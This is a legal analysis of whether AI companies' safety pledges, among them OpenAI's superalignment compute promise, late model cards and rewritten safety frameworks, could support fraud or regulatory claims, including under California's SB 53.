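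The same problem arises under laws that don't require proof of a company's state of mind, such as the UCL, because a promise about the future is usually false only if the company didn't intend to keep it. A claimant could argue that, in saying "we are dedicating" 20%, OpenAI was describing compute it had already set aside, but the words "over the next four years" make the statement sound more like a plan.

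### What would prove OpenAI's intention

People rarely admit that they never meant to keep a promise, so courts let claimants prove it from the circumstances. But they won't infer it from nonperformance alone, as the Daily Journal notes in a guide for lawyers. The most useful evidence would come from OpenAI's own records for the summer and autumn of 2023:

- messages from before the announcement in which executives discussed whether 20% was possible;
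- compute budgets for the second half of 2023, and any forecast running to 2027;
- the amount each team received each quarter, and on which chips;
- the dates of refused flex requests, with the reasons.

A jury could easily find fraud if the budget that OpenAI's leaders approved in June 2023 gave alignment research 1% of compute through 2024 and an executive wrote that the 20% figure was "just for recruiting". If the budget instead raised the team's share to 5% by early 2024, and a revised version cut it that winter, the documents would suggest that OpenAI meant what it said and later changed its mind.

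Some evidence suggests that OpenAI changed its mind after making the pledge. In November 2023 its board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's problems with compute got worse after this, and sources also told him that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share. Leike's complaint when he resigned also concerned "the past few months". If the trouble came from this falling-out, OpenAI could have made the promise sincerely in July.

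One source said instead that the team had these problems from the beginning. That account would help a claimant more, because refusals in August 2023 are much better evidence of what OpenAI intended in July than refusals the following February. Both accounts may be true, since a problem that got worse in November could have existed before then. OpenAI might answer that a team still hiring staff and starting experiments didn't need much compute in its first months.

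Murati's reported remark is the most damaging evidence so far. In *Lazar*, the court quoted an earlier case about a man who "did not intend to (since he knew he could not) perform". If OpenAI's leaders knew in July 2023 that they could not spare the compute, a court could conclude that they never intended to provide it. But the remark describes what Murati thought when Leike complained. She may have reached that view only after demand for ChatGPT grew, and other executives may have disagreed with her. The leaders may also have made the pledge sincerely, even if it was unrealistic.

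Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Retaining staff would have been as good a motive for making a sincere promise as for making a false one.

A claim would also depend on whose intention counts. OpenAI's post appeared under Leike and Sutskever's names. They wanted the compute and presumably hoped to get it, so they are unlikely to have been lying about their own plans. A claimant would need to show that whoever controlled the compute budget approved the promise without meaning to keep it, so messages between senior executives would matter more than anything the team wrote.

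### Researchers recruited on the promise

Researchers who joined OpenAI because of the pledge have the strongest basis for a private claim. The announcement asked machine learning researchers and engineers to apply, including people who had never worked on alignment, so OpenAI can't easily argue that it didn't expect them to rely on the pledge.

The plaintiff in *Lazar*, Andrew Lazar, was president of his family's restaurant equipment company in New York when Rykoff-Sexton, a Los Angeles company, began recruiting him in 1989. He asked for assurances because the job meant moving his wife and two teenage children across the country. According to his complaint, the company promised him secure employment and large pay rises but refused to put this in a written contract, saying "our word is our bond". He alleged that it was planning a merger that would eliminate his job, and that it had a policy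 of limiting rises to 2–3% a year. Rykoff dismissed him in 1992.

The California Supreme Court allowed Lazar's fraud claim to proceed. Rykoff argued that a dismissed employee should have to sue over the contract instead. The court answered that Rykoff could not have forced Lazar to leave New York, and had allegedly lied to get him to do so. At this stage the court had to assume that Lazar's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Rykoff had committed fraud.

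Later cases make such claims more practical. In *Agosta v. Astor* (2004), the California Court of Appeal confirmed that an employer can't escape liability for fraudulent promises about pay by pointing to a clause that lets it dismiss the employee at any time. In *Helmer v. Bingham Toyota Isuzu*, the court held that an employee lured from a secure job by a new employer's false promises could recover lost future income.

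Suppose that in September 2023 a rival laboratory offered Priya, a researcher in Boston, $800,000 a year, and OpenAI offered her $700,000 plus shares. OpenAI's recruiter wrote that Superalignment would have "a fifth of our compute". Priya replied that she was accepting because of the promised compute, and she moved to San Francisco. Her team then got almost none of the compute she needed, and she left the following May.

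Priya's emails are good evidence of reliance, and the recruiter made the promise more definite than the public post had. Because she moved to California for the job, she might also sue under section 970 of the state's Labor Code, as Lazar did. It forbids persuading someone to relocate through knowingly false statements about the kind or character of the work, and allows double damages.

Priya would struggle to prove a loss. She gave up $100,000 a year in salary, but if her OpenAI shares gained $3 million, the company would say the move made her richer. She may have lost several months of important research, but a jury would find it hard to put a price on papers she never wrote. Lazar's losses were much clearer, because he had given up a secure job and could no longer afford his new home. A researcher whose OpenAI shares had not vested when she left would have a better case than Priya.

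An existing OpenAI employee could say the pledge persuaded them to stay. They would need evidence of the alternative they turned down, such as an offer letter from another laboratory.

### Consumers, investors and attorneys general

A ChatGPT subscriber would have a very weak claim. OpenAI made the pledge in a post about research and recruitment, not on a sales page, and it concerned systems that did not exist yet. Even a subscriber who had read the pledge would have to show that she paid because of it.

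Investors may care about the pledge, but breaking it may have helped them financially, because OpenAI probably earned more money if it moved compute from safety research to products. An investor could argue that the shares were riskier than they seemed because OpenAI had no serious plan for controlling its future systems, but would have trouble connecting that to a fall in the shares' value. Rule 10b-5 also requires at least severe recklessness, so an investor would face the same questions about OpenAI's intentions as a researcher would.

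California's attorney general would not have to show that anyone relied on the pledge or lost money. He can also demand OpenAI's budgets before he files a lawsuit, whereas a private claimant generally has to allege fraud in some detail before seeing any internal documents. But California's Unfair Competition Law covers commercial deception, and researchers looking for jobs are not buyers. The state would have a stronger case if it found that OpenAI's sales staff had used the pledge to reassure business customers. The penalties might also be small, since a single blog post could count as one violation, for which the maximum is $2,500.

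### Deadlines

Some of the time limits have already expired. The FTC generally had three years from July 2023 to seek repayment for consumers. Investors had to sue within two years of discovery, and a court would probably find that the press coverage of May 2024 started that period.

California allows three years from discovery to sue for fraud, as Trellis notes. For someone who first learned of the problem from Leike's posts or Kahn's article, the period ends in May 2027. Members of the team could have less time. If a manager refused a researcher's request in October 2023 and admitted that the company had never planned to provide the compute, the researcher's three years ended in October 2026. A refusal alone might not have made her suspect fraud. For a UCL claim over the original announcement, the deadline would be July 2027 if a court counted the four years from the pledge itself. The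 state would have until about August 2028 to bring a UCL claim over OpenAI's statements of summer 2024.

OpenAI would find it awkward to argue both that it has until July 2027 to deliver and that claimants have waited too long. A claimant must prove that OpenAI failed to perform, and the time limit normally starts only once the claim is complete. But if a claimant says OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, the company can argue that the time limit started then. A researcher who waits until July 2027 to be sure of the breach therefore runs a serious risk of missing the time limit, and could ask OpenAI to sign an agreement suspending it.

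### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows that a dispute about broken promises can end without a ruling on the promises. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its nonprofit mission to benefit humanity. The main claims at trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026). A charitable trust claim alleges misuse of money held for a charitable purpose, so Musk didn't have to show that OpenAI's founders were lying when they took his donations.

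After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours on 18 May 2026 and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury thought he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans by 2021, which put his lawsuit outside the three-year limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

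The result therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its founding promises or whether a court would enforce them. But it shows that a jury may look closely at when a claimant became suspicious, and researchers who complained about compute in emails at the time may have documented when they did.

The compute pledge would be easier to prove than the promises Musk relied on. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Sutskever testified that there had never been a promise to remain a nonprofit, and OpenAI's lawyer used this to argue that no charitable trust existed. OpenAI published the 20% figure, so it cannot deny making that pledge. But Musk could point to a $38 million donation, while most researchers were well paid for their time.

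### Would SB 53 cover the same pledge today?

If OpenAI published the same announcement now, SB 53 would probably cover it. The act forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a plan to stop AI systems from "going rogue" seems to be a plan for managing that risk. OpenAI could object that catastrophic risk under the act means risk from its own frontier models, while the pledge concerned systems that nobody had built. A court might accept this, but OpenAI also wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and it was one of the companies trying to build it.

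The attorney general would need to show that the promise was false when OpenAI made it, but not that a researcher had lost money or that the announcement was advertising. OpenAI could rely on the good-faith exception if its leaders honestly and reasonably expected to provide the compute. A rash promise might fail the reasonableness requirement, but the state would first have to persuade the court that a sincere promise could be false.

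It would make more difference if OpenAI put the pledge in its safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so failing to provide the compute could then be a violation even if OpenAI had made the promise sincerely. A careful company would either include a timetable and a method for calculating the compute, or leave the promise out of its framework.

The New Yorker estimated that the pledged compute could be worth more than $1 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would be less than 0.1% of that.

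### How strong is a fraud claim?

A researcher could probably prove that OpenAI made a material promise. The company specified an amount of compute, a period and a purpose, and compute largely determines which experiments a machine learning researcher can run. The promise is harder to enforce because it had no timetable, but it was still more than an empty boast.

Intention is the weakest element on the public evidence. Murati's reported remark and the one account of trouble from the start would justify looking at OpenAI's records, but they are not enough to show that in July 2023 its leaders did not intend to provide the compute, especially when most of Kahn's sources described a problem that got worse after November. The claim would be much stronger if the early budgets contained no provision for the pledge and no plan to add one.

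OpenAI put the pledge and the request for applicants in the same post, which is good evidence that it wanted researchers to act on the pledge. Whether it intended to deceive them depends on the same internal records. Reliance on the pledge will vary from person to person. A recruit who discussed the compute in writing before accepting could prove it, but not one who mainly wanted to work with Sutskever.

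OpenAI's failure to keep the pledge is less certain than the headlines suggest. The company seems to have given the Superalignment team far less compute than its members expected, and it is less likely to deliver the rest now that it has disbanded the team. But the pledge runs until July 2027, research by other teams can count toward it, and no published figure shows how much compute has gone to superintelligence alignment since the pledge was made.

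Damage may be the hardest element for a well-paid researcher to prove, even if OpenAI's records are incriminating. The best claimant would be someone who gave up a better-paid job, cited the pledge in writing as the reason, left OpenAI before gaining much from its shares, and sues before May 2027.

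## Late and missing model safety documentation

A late safety report is easy to prove because anyone can check whether a company has put one online, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much computing power its safety researchers received. It is much harder to show that a company deceived anyone by publishing late or not at all.

| What the company released | Release | Safety document | Promise or duty | Company's explanation |
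|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | White House and Seoul commitments | None reported |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, longer report in June | White House and Seoul commitments | Report was "forthcoming" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | White House and Seoul commitments | "Not a frontier model" |
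| xAI's safety framework | Due 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | xAI's own deadline | None reported |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Seoul commitments | None reported |
| Google's upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | Card for a related model on 19 February | Google's framework, SB 53 | Earlier evaluations still applied |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | SB 53 | None reported |

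### The cases of 2025

Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that browses the web and writes reports. People who paid $200 a month had been using it for more than three weeks when OpenAI published the agent's system card, on the same day it opened the tool to cheaper plans.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" while promoting it as its most capable model. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the model card two weeks later, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series became generally available. Google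 made the series generally available in June and published the longer report that month.

The dispute returned on 29 August 2025, when the campaign group PauseAI released an open letter from UK parliamentarians accusing Google of breaking its international promises. TIME counted 60 signatories, while PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. The letter has no legal force. In a background document, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of its Seoul promise to report publicly on its models, since the first report did come eventually, but of explicitly violating a different promise, to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess a model's risks. Reporters had asked Google in April whether government institutes had tested the model, and Google's failure to answer was itself a breach because it had promised to disclose this.

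OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 and said it beat some of the company's existing models, particularly at programming. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so OpenAI would not publish a separate system card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a model card. The company had never joined the White House commitments (Fortune, 2025), but it had signed the Seoul commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, posted that the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published no results until it released the model card six weeks after launch.

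### Two cases from 2026

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend longer reasoning about a problem. On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro model. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about safety testing, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations.

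A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) calls the upgrade the new model's "technical foundation", which fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. The test scores don't prove it either, because the previous version of Deep Think had already scored 45.1%, so longer reasoning accounts for part of the difference from the ordinary model.

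xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. It was the company's first release since going public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) carries the date 14 July. The Midas Project argued that the company may have broken SB 53 by releasing the model without a transparency report, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* newsletter reported.

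### What compliance scores can prove

Wang and colleagues used companies' disclosures to measure how well they had kept the White House commitments, and found an average score of 53%. The Midas Project (2025) did a similar assessment of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments. On 19 February 2025, days after the deadline for safety frameworks, it reported that most of the companies "failed to live up to every component" of the promise. Presumably each of these companies missed at least one component, but not necessarily all of them.

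The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on whether their practices are good enough, not on whether they keep their promises. In past editions, outside experts graded each company on dozens of indicators. No company got more than a C+ in the July 2026 edition. A company that promised very little could keep all its promises and still get a D.

A court would ask whether a particular statement was false on a particular date, which can't be determined from an average score. A company that satisfies 29 of 30 indicators but lies to its customers about the thirtieth scores 97% and may well be liable. A company that satisfies only four scores about 13%, as Apple did in Wang and colleagues' study, but it has probably deceived nobody if it never claimed to satisfy the rest.

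Scores can still help a claimant modestly. An investigator can use them to decide which documents to request, and they can also be evidence of what a company knew. Suppose evaluators told a developer in March that they could find no safety report for its newest model. If the developer then told customers in April that it publishes a report for every model, it would have trouble calling that statement an honest mistake.

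### Silence and half-truths

A used-car seller who never mentions the brakes has said nothing false about them. Lawyers call this a *pure omission*, and most deception laws treat it more leniently than a half-truth.

The US Supreme Court made this distinction for investors in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored oil products, including a lot of high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply lower the sulphur limit for ships' fuel in 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule with investors. In February 2018 it announced that its storage business had shrunk, and its shares fell by about 41%. Investors pointed out that an SEC regulation requires companies to disclose known trends that are likely to affect their business.

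The Court ruled unanimously that pure omissions cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. The investors had to identify a statement by Macquarie that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

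The ruling matters for SpaceXAI now that it has public shareholders. An investor could not sue under that part of the rule just because the Grok 4.5 card was late, even if SB 53 required it on launch day. The investor would need to point to a statement such as "all our models meet California's disclosure rules". The Court did not decide whether silence could support a claim under the rule's other parts, which cover fraudulent schemes. Section 11, the stricter law for documents filed to sell shares to the public, does cover pure omissions, but only of facts that the law required in the filing or that were needed to keep its other statements from being misleading.

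The FTC makes a similar distinction for consumers. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had known for years that its tractors could spray hot fuel over a driver who loosened the fuel cap, but had not adequately warned owners. The FTC held that the manufacturer's silence was unfair but not deceptive. It reasoned that buyers may be wrong about many things, and that a seller who fails to correct all of them has not necessarily misled anyone. The FTC does treat silence as deceptive when the sale itself implies something untrue, for example that a product is fit for its ordinary use.

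Selling a chatbot probably implies that it works as a chatbot, but it's a stretch to say it also implies that the company tested whether it could help with biological weapons and published the results. An unfairness claim doesn't require an implied statement, but it does require substantial injury, which a missing document doesn't cause by itself.

California's consumer laws leave slightly more room for a claim. In *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), the state's Court of Appeal held that an omission can be actionable if it contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose the omitted fact. Before 2026, a duty to disclose AI safety test results was hard to find. A claimant can now point to SB 53, although a customer would still have to show that she lost money because of the omission.

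Under these rules, Google probably reduced its legal risk by not mentioning safety in its launch announcement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an omission that the newsletter Transformer criticised. A claimant could have challenged an announcement that praised the model's safety testing without giving the results.

### When a missing report becomes misleading

A developer's claim that it always publishes safety reports can become misleading when a report is late or missing. Suppose its website says, "We publish a safety report for every significant model." The developer releases its best model without a report on 1 March, and a bank's purchasing team reads the page on 10 March. The team would conclude either that a report exists or that the developer does not consider the model significant. If neither is true, the page is misleading. The developer could fix it by adding "usually within a month of release"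 or by naming the models that have no report.

Google DeepMind has a page that comes fairly close to this. The company says there that its frontier models undergo rigorous evaluations and that readers can see "the full results" in the safety reports listed below. If Google released a frontier model without a report, it could answer that the sentence covers only the listed models. The word "full" is riskier, because the sentence would be untrue if a report left out a failed test. Offering only "a summary of our results" would be much safer. Google may have good reasons to withhold some results, such as details that would help someone build a weapon, but then it should not call the published results full.

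Google's reply to the parliamentarians is a better example of a possible half-truth. Google told Fortune (2025) that "as part of our development process" its models undergo safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI" (Britain's AI Security Institute), and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But Google reportedly confirmed to TIME that it had not given the institute access to the model before release. If so, Google's statement may still be literally true, because AISI may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro after release, but most readers would take "development process" to mean before the public could use it. Google left out the timing of the tests, which was what the parliamentarians were complaining about.

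Hendrycks's post about Grok 4 could have misled people in a different way. As far as anyone knows, xAI had run the evaluations, as he said. But if the results were alarming, his statement was a half-truth, because people generally assume that a company that mentions its safety tests has passed them. It would also matter whether he was speaking for xAI or only for himself.

### The companies' defences

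The White House text refers to "public" releases and makes no exception for previews. Google could argue that an "experimental" or "preview" release doesn't count, which works for a model shared with 50 outside testers but is unconvincing for one that Google offered to the public and advertised as its best. Customers learn from the label that a product may be unreliable, but not that the safety report isn't ready.

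A better defence is that none of these promises had a deadline. In the Seoul text, companies committed to report publicly but set no date. One could argue that the promise implied publication at release, because a safety report is only useful if people can read it while deciding whether to use the model. Courts read a "reasonable time" into contracts that give no date, but these promises weren't contracts. To find out whether the company deceived anyone, a court would have to decide what readers expected. A delay of three weeks may not have contradicted any definite expectation, though a delay of two years would look more like a decision not to publish.

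The lack of a definition for "significant" helps OpenAI most. GPT-4.1 improved on some earlier models at some tasks, but OpenAI already had models that were stronger at others. The July 2023 White House text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, so GPT-4.1 was probably exempt. But if a company used "significant" in advertising, the FTC would ask how reasonable customers understood it. A company that calls a model a major advance on its sales page but insignificant in its safety policy may have to explain the difference.

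OpenAI can also say that it was open about its decision, since it told a journalist within a day of the launch that GPT-4.1 would not get a system card. Someone who read this could hardly claim to have expected one after that.

Publishing the report later reduces the harm but doesn't undo an earlier deception. Suppose a customer subscribes for $20 a month on 30 March because the company falsely tells her that a safety report is available. The report appears on 16 April, and she cancels after reading it. The statement was still false when she paid, but she has probably lost no more than $20, and a judge would see little point in ordering the company to publish a report that is already online.

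### xAI's missed deadline

xAI's framework is the only one of the 2025 cases in which the company set itself a date. In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, it published a draft framework and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. That meant by 10 May. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that the deadline had passed without a final version. xAI published a fuller framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

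The document was due on a particular day and wasn't available then, so nobody has to interpret the word "significant" or guess what a reasonable delay would be.

xAI had an earlier deadline too, because the Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. Whether it missed that one is debatable. It did publish something in time, but Gallagher describes the draft as consisting largely of placeholders. xAI could say that the Seoul text did not forbid a first draft, and the signatories had accepted that their approaches might change. The deadline in May is simpler because xAI had said itself that the February version needed updating.

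But missing the deadline shows only that xAI broke a promise, and as with OpenAI's computing pledge, a claimant would have to show that the company didn't intend to keep it when it made it. The wording also helps xAI, since a "plan" to publish is less definite than a commitment. The best evidence would be the company's records from February to May. If they showed that nobody had been assigned to write the final version and executives had agreed to shelve it, the announcement would begin to look dishonest. Drafts with comments from lawyers in April would suggest that the work took longer than expected.

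xAI left the draft online after the deadline, but that probably adds little to a claim. Anyone who read in June that an update would arrive by May could see that it was late.

A claimant would also struggle to show that anyone relied on the date. xAI addressed the draft mainly to governments and people who follow AI policy, and probably no one subscribed to Grok because a safety framework was due in May. A business customer might be an exception if it asked for the framework during contract negotiations and xAI's sales staff promised it by 10 May. Without a promise like that, the missed date supports only one of the weaker legal claims, even though it is the easiest breach to prove.

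### What changed in 2026

In April 2025 Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would need to write transparency requirements that companies "can't shirk". California did so five months later. Its law, SB 53, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. The requirement also applies to substantially modified versions of existing models.

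The act removes most of the companies' defences. The report is due by the time the model is deployed, so one published the next day is late. The act defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. An "experimental" model released to 50 testers would probably fall within that exception, but one released to millions of users would not. A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, whatever the company calls it. If GPT-4.1 came out today, OpenAI's records of the computing used to train it would matter more than the company's opinion that it was not a frontier model.

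The state also no longer has to show that a developer made a false statement. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish safety documentation, even if it has deceived nobody.

One uncertainty is what counts as a "substantially modified" version. The upgrade to Deep Think could be a new model, a modified one, or the same model with more computing time per answer. Google would have had to publish a report in the first case and probably in the second, but perhaps not in the third. Any of the three can produce a large jump in performance, so test scores alone can't show which one it was.

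SB 53 itself may also be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. SpaceXAI is challenging a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the statute unconstitutionally forces it to speak. A lower court refused to suspend AB 2013, and SpaceXAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the result may depend on how strictly the appeal judges review compelled disclosures. The lower court required the state to show a valid interest in the information. If the appeal court applies the much stricter test that SpaceXAI wants, SB 53's duty to publish could be at risk too. SB 53's ban on false statements would be easier to defend against this argument, because a company can obey the ban by saying nothing.

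### Assessing the cases

The case over Deep Research is the weakest. OpenAI published a system card within 23 days, none of its promises set a date, and it isn't known to have told subscribers that a card already existed. A claim over GPT-4.1 would be nearly as weak, because it would need an advertisement or sales document in which OpenAI said that all its models came with system cards.

The delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card probably wasn't actionable either, though Google seems to have broken its promise to explain the role of outside testers. Its later statement about AISI is a stronger basis for a claim. An attorney general would need to confirm when the institute got access, show that the statement was commercial, and persuade a court that the timing mattered to customers. The last two would be difficult because Google made the statement in reply to a magazine's question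 about politicians.

xAI clearly missed its May deadline, but there is no public evidence that it meant to. Grok 4 had no card for 42 days, and xAI's Seoul promise gave no date for one. The evaluation results from July 2025 would show whether it was misleading to mention the tests without publishing what they found. If the results were reassuring, there is little left of the case.

The Deep Think case depends on which model the upgrade ran on, which Google could quickly check in its own records. If it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, as the spokesperson said, Google has a decent argument that it owed no new report, though a substantial modification could still have required one. If it ran on an early version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google may have broken SB 53 twice, by deploying a new model without a report and by making a false statement about its compliance with its framework. The good-faith exception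 would not cover the missing report. It might protect the statement if Google's engineers had misinformed the spokesperson, though it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

Grok 4.5 is the strongest case. The state would have to show that training the model took more than 10^26 operations, that customers could use it on 8 July, and that no adequate report was online that day. For a penalty to apply, the company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in 2025, which seems very likely because the affiliates include the social network X. SpaceXAI might argue that its launch post counted as a report. A post could cover the basic items, such as the release date and intended uses, but a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

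The Grok 4.5 card, published on 14 July, may also have gaps. It has no section on outside evaluators, whose involvement a large developer must describe. It also has no section titled loss of control, although xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published that April, had a section on the subject. xAI has stated that its framework "complies with" SB 53 (xAI (2025)), but a late card doesn't make that statement false, because it is about the framework.

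No public enforcement action over Grok 4.5 is known. If the one-year limit for state penalties applies, California has until July 2027 to sue. The six-day delay would probably count as one violation, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million. A judge could set a much lower penalty because the company published a card within a week.

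## Safety frameworks rewritten after publication

Rewriting a safety framework is harder to fault than publishing a report late, because developers usually warn in the framework that they may change it. Critics object that a developer can use this freedom to drop a promise shortly before it has to be kept.

### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) lasted almost sixteen months. On 15 April 2025 the company replaced it with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and announced the change the same day in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

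| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's unsafe release | No exception to the rule that a model's risk must be "medium" or lower after safeguards | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, on conditions | Announcement and change log |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with a "high" score blocking release until safeguards reduced it | Handled under other policies | Announcement and change log |
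| Fine-tuned versions | OpenAI tests versions trained for the particular misuse | Fine-tuning appears only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Change log promises "more detail" on testing |
| Outside audits | Independent third parties "will" audit evaluations | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks it warranted, "when available and feasible" | Not in the change log |

The clause on rivals applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards in that area, but only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly discloses the change, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that a rival's release raises the risk to everyone, which limits what its own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which OpenAI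 had disclosed in the announcement.

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the framework covers only severe harm, which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 version had referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands, so OpenAI had raised the threshold it then used to exclude persuasion. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, which covers part of this subject under "harmful manipulation".

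Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. A model that seems mediocre at virology might do much better after a week of training on virology papers, which is why the 2023 version promised tests on fine-tuned models. The 2025 version still promises to test a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, but testing what a model already knows doesn't show what further training could teach it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the list of changes left out the change to fine-tuning tests. The list does mention testing methods, but not that OpenAI had narrowed a promise.

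The change to outside audits attracted less attention. OpenAI introduced its log with the words "Key changes include", so it never claimed the list was complete.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was writing a third version of the framework because its models were approaching or reaching "Critical", the highest danger level. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Two weeks after the Axios report, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It is unclear whether OpenAI had finished the rewrite by then. Even if it hadn't, "we expect" introduces a forecast, which is false only if OpenAI didn't expect to make the update in time when it said so.

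### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 it required stricter protections, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for models that reached certain dangerous capabilities. One part of ASL-3 protects a model's weights from theft.

Until May, the policy explicitly excluded only one group of potential thieves on Anthropic's staff, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government or under pressure from one. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

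Under the new wording, employees count as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic weakened the standard only slightly if 20 employees out of 1,000 have such access, but if 400 do, the standard no longer covers theft by a large part of the company. A criminal who hijacks one of those employees' accounts may also be hard to stop.

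Anthropic (2026) lists the amendment in its public change log as a "minor revision". The entry gives no reason but refers readers to the changelog in the policy itself. Outsiders didn't discover the change, but they questioned whether it was minor.

### Commitments removed from Anthropic's website

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its transparency page. The Midas Project had noticed the removal, which Anthropic had not announced.

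Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the promises and that other parts of the page still reflected its progress. It said it would add a section showing where its work matched the commitments, to prevent further confusion.

Taking down a page doesn't withdraw a promise, and it isn't a false statement. At most, a reader might conclude that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments, which would have made the company look worse than it was. Anthropic's reply that it "remained committed" matters more legally. It was a statement about the company's current intentions, so a claimant would have to show that Anthropic had privately decided otherwise, and there is no public evidence of that.

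### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Version 2.1* (2025) contains the same sentence.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to publish both roadmaps with detailed safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from its deployed models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a section of recommendations for the whole industry.

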